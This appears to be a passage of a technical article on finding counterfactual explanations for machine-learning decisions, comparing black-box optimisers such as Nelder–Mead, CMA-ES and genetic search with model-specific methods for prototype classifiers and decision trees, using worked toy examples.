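# Black-box solvers and model-specific algorithms for counterfactual explanations: when general optimisers are competitive

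## The search problem and its measures

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input for which a model gives a requested different output. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the same person on £45,000. The applicant learns what to change or contest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way to give people useful information about an automated decision without describing the model's inner workings.

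European case law has since moved in the same direction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case where a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell such a customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, but handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

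In the loan example, an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. An income of £90,000 would probably also have secured it, as might countless combinations of income, debt and savings, but the explanation is only useful if the change is small. Finding a small change that works is an optimisation problem. Researchers use black-box solvers, which rely only on the model's outputs for chosen inputs, and model-specific algorithms, which use the known form of one class of model.

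### Two ways to write the problem

Let x be the original input, x′ the counterfactual, h the model, y′ the requested output and d a distance. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give what is now the standard constrained form, here with d for their cost function:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = y′

Some papers call the measure of change a cost because the effort a change takes depends on the domain, though many toolboxes default to a standard mathematical norm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) and some other works require only a different output, h(x′) ≠ h(x), rather than a specified class. The two requirements are equivalent when there are two classes, but with more than two, a different output is easier to reach than a specified one.

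Wachter and colleagues had started from a single weighted objective, in which f is the model's numerical score:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Read literally, the maximum over λ is infinite at any point that misses the target, so the formula restates the constraint. In practice they fix λ, solve for x′, raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, put the weight on the other term and allow any loss ℓ:

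minimise ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · d(x, x′)

For the same loss, C corresponds to 1/λ, so a small C gives the right output more weight relative to a short distance. Replacing a constraint with a penalty for violating it is known as a penalty method. Any solver for unconstrained problems can handle the resulting problem, but the minimiser of the weighted sum may not be a counterfactual.

### Validity, proximity and sparsity

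Validity is the plain matter of whether the proposed counterfactual gets the requested output. A method's validity rate is the share of cases in which it does:

validity rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

where n is the number of inputs to explain and the bracket counts 1 when the equation holds and 0 otherwise.

Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and smaller is better. The common choices are the L1 or Manhattan distance and the L2 or Euclidean distance:

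L1: ‖x′ − x‖₁ = Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|

L2: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² )

Distances measured in raw units are nearly meaningless, since a change of £1,000 in income would far outweigh a change of ten years in age. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median. Another option is to divide by the feature's range.

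Sparsity is the number of features changed, also called the L0 count:

L0: ‖x′ − x‖₀ = the number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ

Numerical optimisers tend to make tiny changes to features that should stay fixed, so *GradCFA* (2026), which describes a method for neural networks, counts a feature as changed only if it moves by at least a user-set tolerance. The term "sparsity" causes more trouble than the tolerance, because papers define it in opposite ways. *FlowCF* (2026), a paper on tables that mix numbers and categories, defines it as the fraction of features changed, where lower is better, while the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it as the fraction unchanged, where higher is better. Reporting the number of changed features avoids this confusion.

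None of the three measures means much alone. *FlowCF*, for instance, averages distance over valid counterfactuals only, which is reasonable, but a method that fails on the hard cases can then have a misleadingly short average distance. Proximity and sparsity can also conflict. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some methods minimise the set of changed features, while others accept more changes so long as the total shift stays small. According to *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), early work concentrated on validity and proximity, and studies still define their metrics differently enough to make rankings unstable.

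Plausibility requires the counterfactual to resemble inputs that really occur. Actionability requires it to change only what the person can change, which rules out lowering an applicant's age.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model accepts an applicant when 2a + b ≥ 4, and the original input is (0, 0). The applicant needs four points to be accepted. Each unit of a adds two points, and each unit of b adds one.

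L1 distance counts a unit of change equally in either feature, so all of the change should go into a, which has the larger weight in the score 2a + b. The closest counterfactual is (2, 0), at a distance of 2 and with one feature changed. No shorter distance is possible because 2a + b never exceeds 2(|a| + |b|), so a score of 4 requires an L1 distance of at least 2.

Under L2 distance, the shortest route to the line 2a + b = 4 is perpendicular to it, running in the direction (2, 1) and meeting the line at (1.6, 0.8). Both features change because L2 distance squares the change in each one. A second unit of change in one feature adds more to the total than the first did, so spreading the change across both features keeps the distance smaller.

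| Counterfactual | L1 distance | L2 distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.79 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The point (2, 0) is optimal under L1 distance, and (1.6, 0.8) is optimal under L2. An exact L2 solver therefore returns a point that is 20% farther away in L1 than (2, 0) and changes one more feature, which does not indicate a fault in the solver. The choice of distance affects sparsity even before an optimiser is chosen. The L0 count can also mislead, because it ranks (0, 4) equal to (2, 0) although (0, 4) is twice as far away.

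Minimising L1 distance tends to change few features, but this depends on the scaling. If a unit of a were weighted more than twice as heavily as a unit of b, the L1 optimum would move to (0, 4). At exactly twice the weight, every point on the line between (2, 0) and (0, 4) would tie, and all but the two endpoints change both features.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues compared two distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they looked for the nearest input that gave an average prediction. The grade-point average changed for all five students under a squared L2 distance normalised by standard deviation, but for none under an L1 distance normalised by median absolute deviation. For the first student, both distances lowered the exam score from 39 to 34, but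 L2 also lowered the grade-point average from 3.1 to 3.0, which lengthens the explanation and tells the student almost nothing. The two distances differed in scaling as well as norm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, but the result is consistent with L1 favouring changes to fewer features.

The same toy model shows what the weighted form does to validity. Take the squared gap between the score and 4 as the loss, and squared L2 as the distance:

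minimise (2a + b − 4)² + C · (a² + b²)

The solution is a = 8/(5 + C) and b = 4/(5 + C), which gives a score of 20/(5 + C). The score is 3.33 at C = 1 and 3.92 at C = 0.1, and both scores still result in refusal. The score reaches 4 only in the limit as C goes to zero, which is why the 2017 procedure keeps raising λ and needs a stopping rule.

A zero-one loss, by contrast, is 1 for any invalid point and 0 for any valid one. Combined with L1 distance, it gives exactly (2, 0) for every C below 0.5. Above 0.5 it gives the original input back, because the objective there is 1, which is then lower than the 2C at (2, 0). The drawback is that this loss is flat except at the boundary, so a search can't use it to choose a direction.

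### What a method may know about the model

The optimisers a user can use depend on how much of the model they can access. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) distinguished between access to predictions only, to gradients, and to the complete internals. Of the 29 methods they tabulated, ten needed only predictions, nine needed gradients, eight needed the complete internals, and two could use either predictions or gradients.

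A user with access only to a model's predictions can submit an input and read the output; one such evaluation is a query. An outside auditor may be in this position, as may a firm that buys credit scores through an interface. A black-box solver needs only this access. Queries can be expensive, however, and Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, describe the large numbers of queries that existing methods require as impractical where access is limited. A distance that uses median absolute deviations also requires the training data, which someone with only a prediction interface does not have, as Artelt and Hammer pointed out in 2019.

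Gradients also give the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, which provides a direction to search in. Neural networks and logistic regression have gradients, but a decision tree has no useful ones because its output is constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps.

Full access to a model's internals means knowing its weights, stored prototypes or split thresholds. Knowing the rule 2a + b ≥ 4 reduced the search above to a few lines of algebra, and knowing the weights also simplifies the search for linear classifiers with any number of continuous features. Artelt and Hammer show that the problem becomes a linear program under the weighted L1 distance and a convex quadratic program under the L2 distance. Standard software solves both to the optimum.

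Gurobi and CP-SAT are general-purpose mathematical programming solvers, but they are not black-box, because the user must write out the problem as variables and constraints. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) applies CP-SAT to tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Its formulation needs a variable for every leaf, an interval for every gap between neighbouring thresholds, and constraints that tie the leaves to the intervals and the leaf scores to the requested class. A user who can only query the model cannot write this formulation, because they do not have the thresholds.

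Titles and labels are a poor guide to how much access a method needs to the model. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, translate the whole model into a logical formula and pass it to a solver that checks whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. Their method works with different types of model but needs all of the model's internals. According to the 2026 survey on combinatorial optimisation, the model must be expressible in linear arithmetic and if-then branches. The same survey also applies "model-agnostic" to methods based on gradient descent. Wachter and colleagues have "without Opening the Black Box" in their title but used Adam, a gradient method, in all their experiments; the model's internals are hidden from the person who receives the explanation. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada,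 Teofili and colleagues, 2021) uses a black-box solver, although its term "constraint problem solver" suggests something similar to CP-SAT. The solver proposes candidates and scores them by calling the prediction function.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee finding the closest counterfactual. An exact method returns a counterfactual and a proof that no closer one exists under the chosen distance. A heuristic provides no such proof, and many model-specific algorithms are heuristics. Artelt and colleagues observe that most methods in the literature are heuristics too.

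Opinions differ on how much the optimiser matters. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues called the choice "relatively unimportant", based on small neural networks with three and eight input features. Two years later Artelt and Hammer wrote that computing good counterfactuals for a black-box model can be very difficult, and they favoured model-specific methods wherever the model's internals are available. Khouna and colleagues now report that heuristics for tree ensembles regularly produce changes larger than necessary, in some cases more than ten times the smallest possible change, although several of these heuristics exploit the structure of the trees. These statements concern different models and different competing methods, so all of them may be right. It remains unclear how much knowledge of a model's structure improves distance, number of changed features, validity or running time, and when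 the improvement is so small that a general optimiser would do as well.

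## How black-box solvers search

A black-box solver repeatedly proposes inputs, queries the model on each, computes a score for each, and uses the scores to choose the next inputs. Most solvers minimise this score and can't take validity as a separate constraint, so the user has to build validity into the score. A poor result can therefore come from the formula for the score as well as from the search.

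### Turning validity into a cost

Take again the model that accepts when 2a + b ≥ 4, with the original input at (0, 0), and suppose that each query returns the score 2a + b. A penalty method can charge an amount ρ for every point by which the score falls short:

minimise |a| + |b| + ρ · max(0, 4 − 2a − b)

At (0, 0) the distance is zero and the shortfall is 4, so the objective is 4ρ. At (2, 0) the shortfall is zero and the objective is 2 for any ρ. With ρ = 0.4, the objective at (0, 0) is only 1.6, and the minimum is there even though the model rejects that input. With ρ = 1, the objective at (0, 0) is 4, and the minimum is at (2, 0), the closest counterfactual.

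The switch happens at ρ = 0.5. Increasing a by 1 adds 1 to the distance and removes 2ρ from the penalty, so moving lowers the total only when 2ρ is greater than 1. Above that threshold the minimum is exactly valid, whereas with the squared penalty in the earlier example it never was. Someone who can only query the model does not know the threshold in advance, so they still have to keep raising the weight, as Wachter and colleagues did.

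Even a perfect solver would return an invalid answer at a weight of ρ = 0.4, so a better solver would not help. To check whether the search or the weight caused an invalid answer, the user can compute the objective at any valid point they already have. If that point has a lower objective than the solver's answer, the search failed. If it has a higher one, the weight is more likely the cause.

Setting ρ very high protects validity but makes the search harder. The point (1, 2) scores exactly 4 at a distance of 3. For any ρ above 1, changing one feature alone makes the objective worse, because increasing it adds distance and decreasing it adds more to the penalty than it takes off the distance. The objective improves only if a rises and b falls at the same time, so a solver that changes one feature at a time gets stuck at (1, 2), where the distance is 50% greater than at the optimum.

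### Nelder–Mead

The Nelder–Mead method, also called downhill simplex, dates from 1965 and is perhaps the most widely used method of its kind, according to Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*. With n features it keeps n + 1 points, the corners of a shape called a simplex, which is a triangle when n = 2. Each iteration tries to replace the worst corner w. Let c be the average of the other corners. The method first reflects w through c, to the point c + (c − w), and then follows these rules:

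- If the reflected point beats every corner, try going twice as far (expansion) and keep the better of the two points.
- If it beats the second-worst corner but not the best, keep it.
- If it beats only the worst corner, try half the distance (outside contraction) and keep the better of the two.
- If it beats no corner, try the point halfway between w and c (inside contraction) and keep that if it improves on w.
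- If that fails too, move every corner part of the way towards the best one (shrink).

In the example with ρ = 2, the starting points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have objective values of 8, 5 and 7. The search then runs as follows.

| Worst corner | Points tried, with objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1): 4; (1.5, 1.5): 3 | expand to (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 1) | (2.5, 0.5): 3 | reflect to (2.5, 0.5) |
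| (1, 0) | (3, 2): 5; (1.5, 0.5): 3 | contract to (1.5, 0.5) |

After eight queries, all three corners have an objective value of 3, while the optimum is 2. Nelder and Mead proposed stopping when the values at the corners are nearly equal. That rule would end the search here and return an answer 50% farther away than the optimum. A rule that also checks the size of the triangle lets the search continue, and the next step improves the objective. The implementation in *Multidimensional derivative-free optimization* (2025), a study of energy calculations in physics, checks both the values and the size. When progress stalls, it builds a smaller simplex around the best point and restarts.

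The method needs n + 1 queries to start and usually one or two per iteration, though a shrink adds another n. The number of iterations it needs is less clear. Larson and colleagues describe smooth, strictly convex functions of only two variables on which it keeps contracting towards a point that is not the minimum. Cao, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method*, knew of no proven convergence rate for Nelder–Mead. For a simpler method that only reflects and shrinks, they proved a worst-case bound of order n³/ε² iterations on smooth functions, where ε is the gradient size at which the search may stop. The bound does not apply to the objective above, which has kinks, or to tree ensembles, whose outputs jump.

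Nelder–Mead works with real numbers, so categorical features must be converted to numbers first. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, encoded each category as an integer, let the method treat it as a real number, and rounded at the end. If single is 0, married is 1 and divorced is 2, the encoding places married between the other two even though the categories have no natural order, and rounding 1.4 to 1 can make a valid counterfactual invalid.

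### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, searches with a cloud of random points whose position, size and shape change as it learns. In each generation it draws λ points from a normal distribution:

x′ₖ = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C the covariance matrix that sets its shape. Hansen (2016) describes the cycle in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. The method evaluates and ranks the points, then moves m to a weighted average of the better half. It stretches C along directions that have led to good points. Finally, it increases σ if recent moves of m point the same way and reduces it if they cancel out.

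Learning the cloud's shape helps in places like (1, 2), where a has to rise while b falls. Points that make both changes rank best, so the cloud lengthens along that diagonal and more of the later samples combine the two changes.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates by objective value, so doubling every value changes nothing. The scale of the model's score still matters, because replacing log-odds with probabilities changes how much added distance a gain in score can offset, and therefore changes the ranking of candidates by the sum of the two.

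The default λ is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which gives 6 queries per generation for two features, 10 for ten and 17 for a hundred. The number of generations grows much faster, because C has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries (55 for ten features and 5,050 for a hundred) and one of its two learning rates is roughly 2/n². Hansen's sample program caps a run at 1,000n² queries, which is 100,000 for ten features and 10 million for a hundred. A run can stop far below this cap, but the formula roughly shows how the number of queries grows with n.

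In 2019 Artelt and Hammer recommended evolutionary algorithms, such as CMA-ES, partly because they handle categorical features easily. Genetic search does, but standard CMA-ES samples real numbers, as Hansen describes, so it needs the same encoding and rounding as Nelder–Mead.

### Genetic search

Genetic search creates new candidates by recombining existing ones. Virgolin and Fracaros built a version for counterfactuals called CoGS. It starts with 1,000 candidates. For each of a candidate's d features, it copies the original input's value with probability 2/d and otherwise picks a value at random. In every generation, crossover swaps feature values between two random parents, and mutation changes each feature with probability 1/d. A mutated numerical feature shifts by at most 12.5% of its range in their settings, and a mutated categorical feature switches to another category. Selection then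 compares candidates two at a time and keeps the better one for the next generation.

A label is enough for this search. The loss in their experiments is

½ · (scaled distance) + ½ · (share of features changed) + (1 if the label is wrong)

The distance and the share each lie between 0 and 1, so a valid candidate never scores above 1 and an invalid one never scores below 1. The failure at ρ = 0.4 can't happen with this formula. If a solver using it returns an invalid point when a valid one with a loss below 1 exists, the error comes from the search.

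Unchanged numerical features have to come from values copied from the original input at the start, because a random shift almost never restores a number to its exact original value. With 20 features, each original value appears in about 100 of the 1,000 initial candidates, and crossover can combine several of them in one candidate.

A run of 100 generations evaluates on the order of 100,000 candidates. The user sets this limit, and it does not rise automatically with the number of features, so a run covers less of the search space when there are more. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an open-source Python library, also offers a genetic mode, which its source code describes as similar to an earlier method called GeCo.

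### Growing spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, assumed that the user can see only the classifier's labels, not its scores or the training data. Their growing spheres method samples points evenly inside a small ball around the original input. If any point has a different label, the method halves the radius and samples again, in case there is a closer boundary. Once every sampled point has the original label, it samples in shells slightly farther out each time until it finds a different label. It keeps the closest point with a different label and then tries to reduce the number of changed features.

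The search sampled 10,000 points per shell and started with shells 0.001 thick. At that thickness, reaching a counterfactual at a distance of 0.5 takes about 500 shells and 5 million queries. Virgolin and Fracaros used 2,000 points and a first radius of 0.1, which takes far fewer queries but makes the search coarser.

A worse problem, as Artelt and Hammer pointed out, is that growing spheres can miss close counterfactuals when there are many features. Suppose the boundary is flat and a shell lies at twice the boundary's distance. With two features, a third of the shell is on the far side of the boundary. With ten features the share is about 6%, and with a hundred it is about one in 20 million. Samples of 10,000 will then usually miss the far side, and the first counterfactual the search finds will be much farther away than the closest one. Growing spheres also treats every feature as a number,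 so categories again need encoding and rounding.

### Random sampling in DiCE

DiCE's simplest query-only mode draws features independently at random, as DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* explains. By default, the code makes 1,000 copies of the original input and replaces one randomly chosen feature in each with a random value. If too few copies are valid, it replaces another randomly chosen feature in each copy and queries again. Asking for more counterfactuals therefore tends to produce answers with more changed features.

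The sampling takes at most 1,000 queries per feature that may vary. It draws categories directly, without needing to order them, and in principle it needs only labels. However, it does not favour values close to the original. If income must reach £45,000, a draw of £90,000 is as acceptable as one of £46,000, so getting a closer result depends on ranking the candidates or adjusting them afterwards.

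### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each query, which makes sense when queries are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the result for any untried input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score for querying that input. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting worse results as zero. The solver queries the input with the highest score, refits the model and repeats.

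*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) showed that a Gaussian process can guide the search better when it is fitted to the model's scores than when it is fitted to the final objective. Suppose the target score is 1, and the solver has found scores of 0 at one input and 2 at another. If the model is continuous, its score must equal 1 somewhere between them. A Gaussian process fitted to the scores can predict a good point there, whereas one fitted to the objective has only two poor results and no sign of anything better between them. In the paper's two-feature test, fitting the scores located the target region within seven or eight queries, while fitting the objective had made no meaningful progress after eight.

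This advantage depends on the model returning a score, because labels alone would give the Gaussian process only a step function to fit. The search is guaranteed to reach the best counterfactual only as the number of queries goes to infinity. Refitting a standard Gaussian process also takes time that grows with the cube of the number of queries, and adding features enlarges the space to search. Categorical features need a special encoding or a Gaussian process designed for mixed data.

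The user can directly limit how many features change. For a 0.41 km taxi ride in New York, Spooner and colleagues asked what would make the model's predicted duration 20% longer. With one change allowed, the search added 2.16 km to the distance. With two, it added 1.12 km and moved the ride to a weekday two days later. When they asked for a 100% increase, the search reached only about 58%. The solver alone could not have proved that some of their targets were out of reach, but a brute-force check confirmed it.

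| Method | Needs from the model | Categories | Queries as features increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | a score, unless it starts near valid points | encode and round | n + 1 to start; iterations hard to predict |
| CMA-ES | a ranking, best based on a score | encode and round | few per generation; generations grow steeply |
| Genetic search | a label | swaps them directly | population × generations, set by the user |
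| Growing spheres | a label | encode and round | samples needed per shell grow very steeply |
| Random sampling (DiCE) | a label | draws them directly | up to 1,000 per feature |
| Bayesian optimisation | a score | special encoding | budget set by the user; coverage thins out |

### Near-zero changes and how to remove them

Solvers that work with real numbers rarely leave a feature exactly as it was. CMA-ES draws every feature from a continuous distribution, so the probability of drawing a feature's exact original value is zero. Growing spheres samples random directions, which almost always change every feature. Nelder–Mead builds new corners of its simplex by averaging old ones, so a feature changed in one corner soon changes in the others.

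Suppose one of these solvers stops at (1.99, 0.03) in the example. The point is valid, with a score of 4.01, and it is nearly optimal for proximity because its L1 distance of 2.02 is only 1% above the minimum. But it is not optimal for sparsity, because it changes two features and (2, 0) changes only one.

Adding the number of changed features to the objective does little to help such a solver. The count is 2 at both (1.99, 0.03) and (1.995, 0.015), so moving b closer to zero doesn't lower the count until b is exactly zero. Ignoring changes below some tolerance can be misleading. The count at (1.99, 0.03) would then be 1, but a person who changed only a, to 1.99, would score 3.98 and be refused.

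The usual remedy is to reset features after the search. Growing spheres restores the feature with the smallest change to its original value, queries the model, and moves to the next smallest. When a reset loses the required label, it stops and returns the last valid point. This takes at most one query per changed feature. In Laugel and colleagues' test on news articles with 58 features, no explanation changed more than 17 features after this pass. On (1.99, 0.03), however, the first reset fails, so both features stay changed. Because the pass stops at the first failure, it can also keep a useless change. If a third feature with no effect on the model had moved by 0.05, the pass would stop at b before testing that feature.

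DiCE's pass applies to continuous features. According to the *explainer base* file in its source code, the user can choose a linear search, which moves a value back in small steps, or a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval. For a change of 1,000 steps, linear search may take 1,000 queries and binary search about ten. Binary search is only reliable if the model's output moves in one direction as the feature changes, because otherwise a valid midpoint is weak evidence about the points on either side.

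Resetting alone cannot get from (1.99, 0.03) to (2, 0), because a has to move farther from its original value. A reset-and-repair pass can do this. It sets b to zero, which makes the result invalid, then looks for the smallest extra change to another already changed feature that restores validity. Here it moves a from 1.99 to 2, and the total distance falls from 2.02 to 2.

Repairs take more queries. If each repair uses a ten-step binary search and the pass tries every other changed feature as the partner, one round with k changed features needs up to 10k(k − 1) queries for repairs, plus k for resets. For 20 changed features, that is at most 3,820 queries, far fewer than a genetic run of 100,000. The pass is still a heuristic, because it tests one exchange at a time and can miss an improvement that requires resetting two features together.

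### Flat regions and starting points

When the model returns only labels, the objective values of refused inputs near the original differ only because of their distance from it. If a fixed penalty of 10 for any invalid point replaces the graded penalty in the example, the Nelder–Mead starting points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have objectives of 10, 11 and 11. The best corner is the original input, and the first step moves (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.5). As long as no trial point reaches the valid side, the triangle keeps shrinking towards (0, 0), because the labels don't indicate which direction leads to the valid side and the distance term favours points closer to the original.

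If one corner starts at (3, 0) instead, its objective is 3, the lowest of the three, and the search can work back from the valid side. This fits Virgolin and Fracaros's observation that, with their label-only loss, Nelder–Mead did well when counterfactuals were close to the original input but usually failed when they were farther away. Starting with widely spread samples helps CMA-ES for the same reason.

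Scores do not always solve this problem. A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so a small step may change the distance to the original input but not the score. When many candidates have equal values, Hansen suggests enlarging the step size or, preferably, reconsidering the objective. He also describes ranking invalid points below all valid ones and ordering them by distance to one known valid point, which gives the search a direction. But he recommends this for problems whose optimum lies well inside the valid region, and the closest counterfactual normally lies at its edge.

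The starting point can also determine which counterfactual the solver finds. Suppose the example model also accepts anyone with a ≤ −1. The closest counterfactual to (0, 0) is then (−1, 0), at a distance of 1. A local search that starts from a valid point such as (3, 0) will probably settle near (2, 0), which is twice as far away. The direct path from there to (−1, 0) crosses inputs that the model rejects, and any path around them must first move much farther from the original input.

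Restarting Nelder–Mead around its best point can restore a collapsed simplex, but it leaves the search in the same region. Fresh starting points or a larger population give a better chance of reaching another region. Hansen recommends restarting CMA-ES with a larger population each time, which improves the global search but slows convergence. A training example that already has the requested label is also a useful starting point, if the user has the data. Ten starts use about ten times as many queries as one, and even if they all lead to the same counterfactual, a closer one may exist in a region that none of them reached.

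## How model-specific algorithms use structure

When the model's form is known, an algorithm can often list the regions of valid inputs rather than rely on a search to find them. Many model-specific algorithms divide the valid inputs into pieces with simple shapes, find the point in each piece closest to the original input, and keep the closest of all. The answer is exact if the list is complete and the search within each piece is exact. Single decision trees and the simpler prototype classifiers meet both conditions. Tree ensembles have too many pieces to list naively, and some prototype classifiers have pieces with awkward shapes, so these models need either a search that takes more computation or a shortcut that doesn't guarantee an exact answer.

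### Prototype classifiers with one metric

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, used this rule to turn the search into a handful of small optimisation problems. Let p be a prototype with the requested label and q a prototype with another label. The input x′ is at least as close to p as to q when

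‖x′ − p‖² ≤ ‖x′ − q‖²

Multiplying out both sides gives

x′·x′ − 2p·x′ + p·p ≤ x′·x′ − 2q·x′ + q·q

The term x′·x′ is the only part that isn't linear in x′, and it cancels because it is the same on both sides:

2(p − q)·x′ ≥ p·p − q·q

With an accepting prototype at (3.2, 1.6) and a refusing one at (0, 0), this becomes 6.4a + 3.2b ≥ 12.8. Dividing by 3.2 gives 2a + b ≥ 4, the rule from the earlier examples. The boundary crosses the line between the two prototypes at its midpoint, (1.6, 0.8), which is also the closest counterfactual to (0, 0) under L2 distance.

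Some versions of LVQ learn a matrix Ω that weights the features, and measure squared distance as (x′ − p)ᵀΩ(x′ − p). If all prototypes share the same Ω, the quadratic term x′ᵀΩx′ still cancels and the constraint stays linear. If Ω weights squared differences in b four times as heavily as those in a, the same two prototypes give a + 2b ≥ 3.2, and the closest counterfactual to (0, 0) under L1 distance moves from (2, 0) to (0, 1.6).

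A model usually has several prototypes per class, so the algorithm loops over them:

1. Take a prototype p with the requested label.
2. Minimise the distance from x to x′, subject to x′ being closer to p than to every prototype with a different label.
3. Keep the result if it is closer to x than the best one so far.
4. Repeat with the next prototype that has the requested label.

The nearest prototype to any input with the requested label is one of these, so the input satisfies the constraints in at least one round. The best result across all rounds is therefore the closest counterfactual, apart from a small margin that keeps it off the boundary. Each round has a solution because p itself satisfies the constraints, and there is no penalty weight to tune. For a classifier of the ten digits with three prototypes per digit, the loop solves three problems with 27 constraints each, which a user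 can run in parallel.

The loop's result also doesn't depend on a starting point. Suppose the example has a second accepting prototype at (0, 3), which makes every input with b ≥ 1.5 valid too. A local search can get stuck at (2, 0). The loop solves one problem for each accepting prototype, finds (2, 0) at a distance of 2 and (0, 1.5) at a distance of 1.5, and returns (0, 1.5) because it is closer.

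### Why L1 distance leaves features unchanged

The absolute values in the L1 distance are not linear, but a standard trick removes them. The program gets one extra variable βⱼ per feature and takes this form:

minimise Σⱼ βⱼ subject to βⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and βⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ

together with the prototype constraints. At the optimum each βⱼ equals the size of the change in feature j, so the objective is the L1 distance. Everything is now linear, so each round is a linear program, as for linear classifiers. L2 distance again gives a convex quadratic program.

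Artelt and Hammer chose the L1 distance to get sparse results. With a single constraint, minimising L1 changes only the most effective feature, as in the first worked example, while minimising L2 spreads the change over every feature that helps.

With several constraints, changing one feature may not satisfy them all. But a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of changed features is at most the number of constraints that hold with equality. A two-class model with three prototypes per class has three prototype constraints in each round, so at most three features need to change, even if the input has 500. The others keep their exact original values, which makes a reset pass unnecessary.

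With 27 constraints and ten features, this limit rules out nothing. Each upper or lower bound on a feature adds another constraint, which loosens the limit. When several solutions tie for best, some solvers return a mixture of them instead of a corner, and the limit may then not hold. The L1 optimum also may not change the fewest features possible, because two small changes can add up to less than one large one.

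### When each prototype has its own metric

Some LVQ models learn a separate matrix for each prototype or class. The quadratic terms x′ᵀΩₚx′ and x′ᵀΩ_qx′ then no longer cancel, and their difference has the matrix Ωₚ − Ω_q. This matrix need not be positive semidefinite, even when Ωₚ and Ω_q both are. The constraint can therefore be non-convex, so a straight line between two inputs that satisfy it may pass through inputs that violate it.

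Suppose the accepting prototype is at (3, 0) and uses ordinary squared distance, while the refusing prototype is at (0, 0) and multiplies squared distances by four. The model accepts when

(a − 3)² + b² ≤ 4(a² + b²)

which simplifies to (a + 1)² + b² ≥ 4. The valid inputs are those on or outside a circle of radius 2 around (−1, 0), so the valid region has a hole in it. From the original input (−2, 0), the closest counterfactual is (−3, 0), at a distance of 1.

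Solving problems with such constraints exactly is NP-hard in general, so Artelt and Hammer use an approximate procedure. They write the constraint as a difference of two convex functions and start at the accepting prototype. At each step they replace the second function with its tangent at the current point, solve the resulting convex problem and move to its solution. In the example, if every step must satisfy the constraint, a goes from 3 to 1.58, 1.08 and 1.00. The procedure settles at (1, 0), which is three times as far from (−2, 0) as the closest counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer's version penalises violations instead of forbidding them, which may help it avoid stopping at some of these distant points, but it has no proof of optimality either. A tailored method for these models is therefore a heuristic that depends on its starting point, much like a black-box solver.

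Constraints for other classifiers also divide into easy and hard ones. In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) derive linear constraints for logistic regression and linear support vector machines, and quadratic, generally non-convex constraints for quadratic discriminant analysis and Gaussian naive Bayes. Their constraints preserve a prediction, whereas counterfactual constraints change it, but both have the same form.

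### Single decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "a > 4?" to an input and returns the label stored in the leaf the input reaches. The conditions on the way to a leaf define a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that the closest counterfactual must lie in one of the boxes with the requested label, so a solver only needs to find the closest point in each of those boxes and compare them.

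Finding that point takes one comparison per limit. If a feature is below its lower limit, raise it to the limit. If it is above its upper limit, lower it to the limit. Otherwise leave it alone. This is known as clamping, and it is the same as taking the median of three numbers:

x′ⱼ = median(xⱼ, lower limitⱼ, upper limitⱼ)

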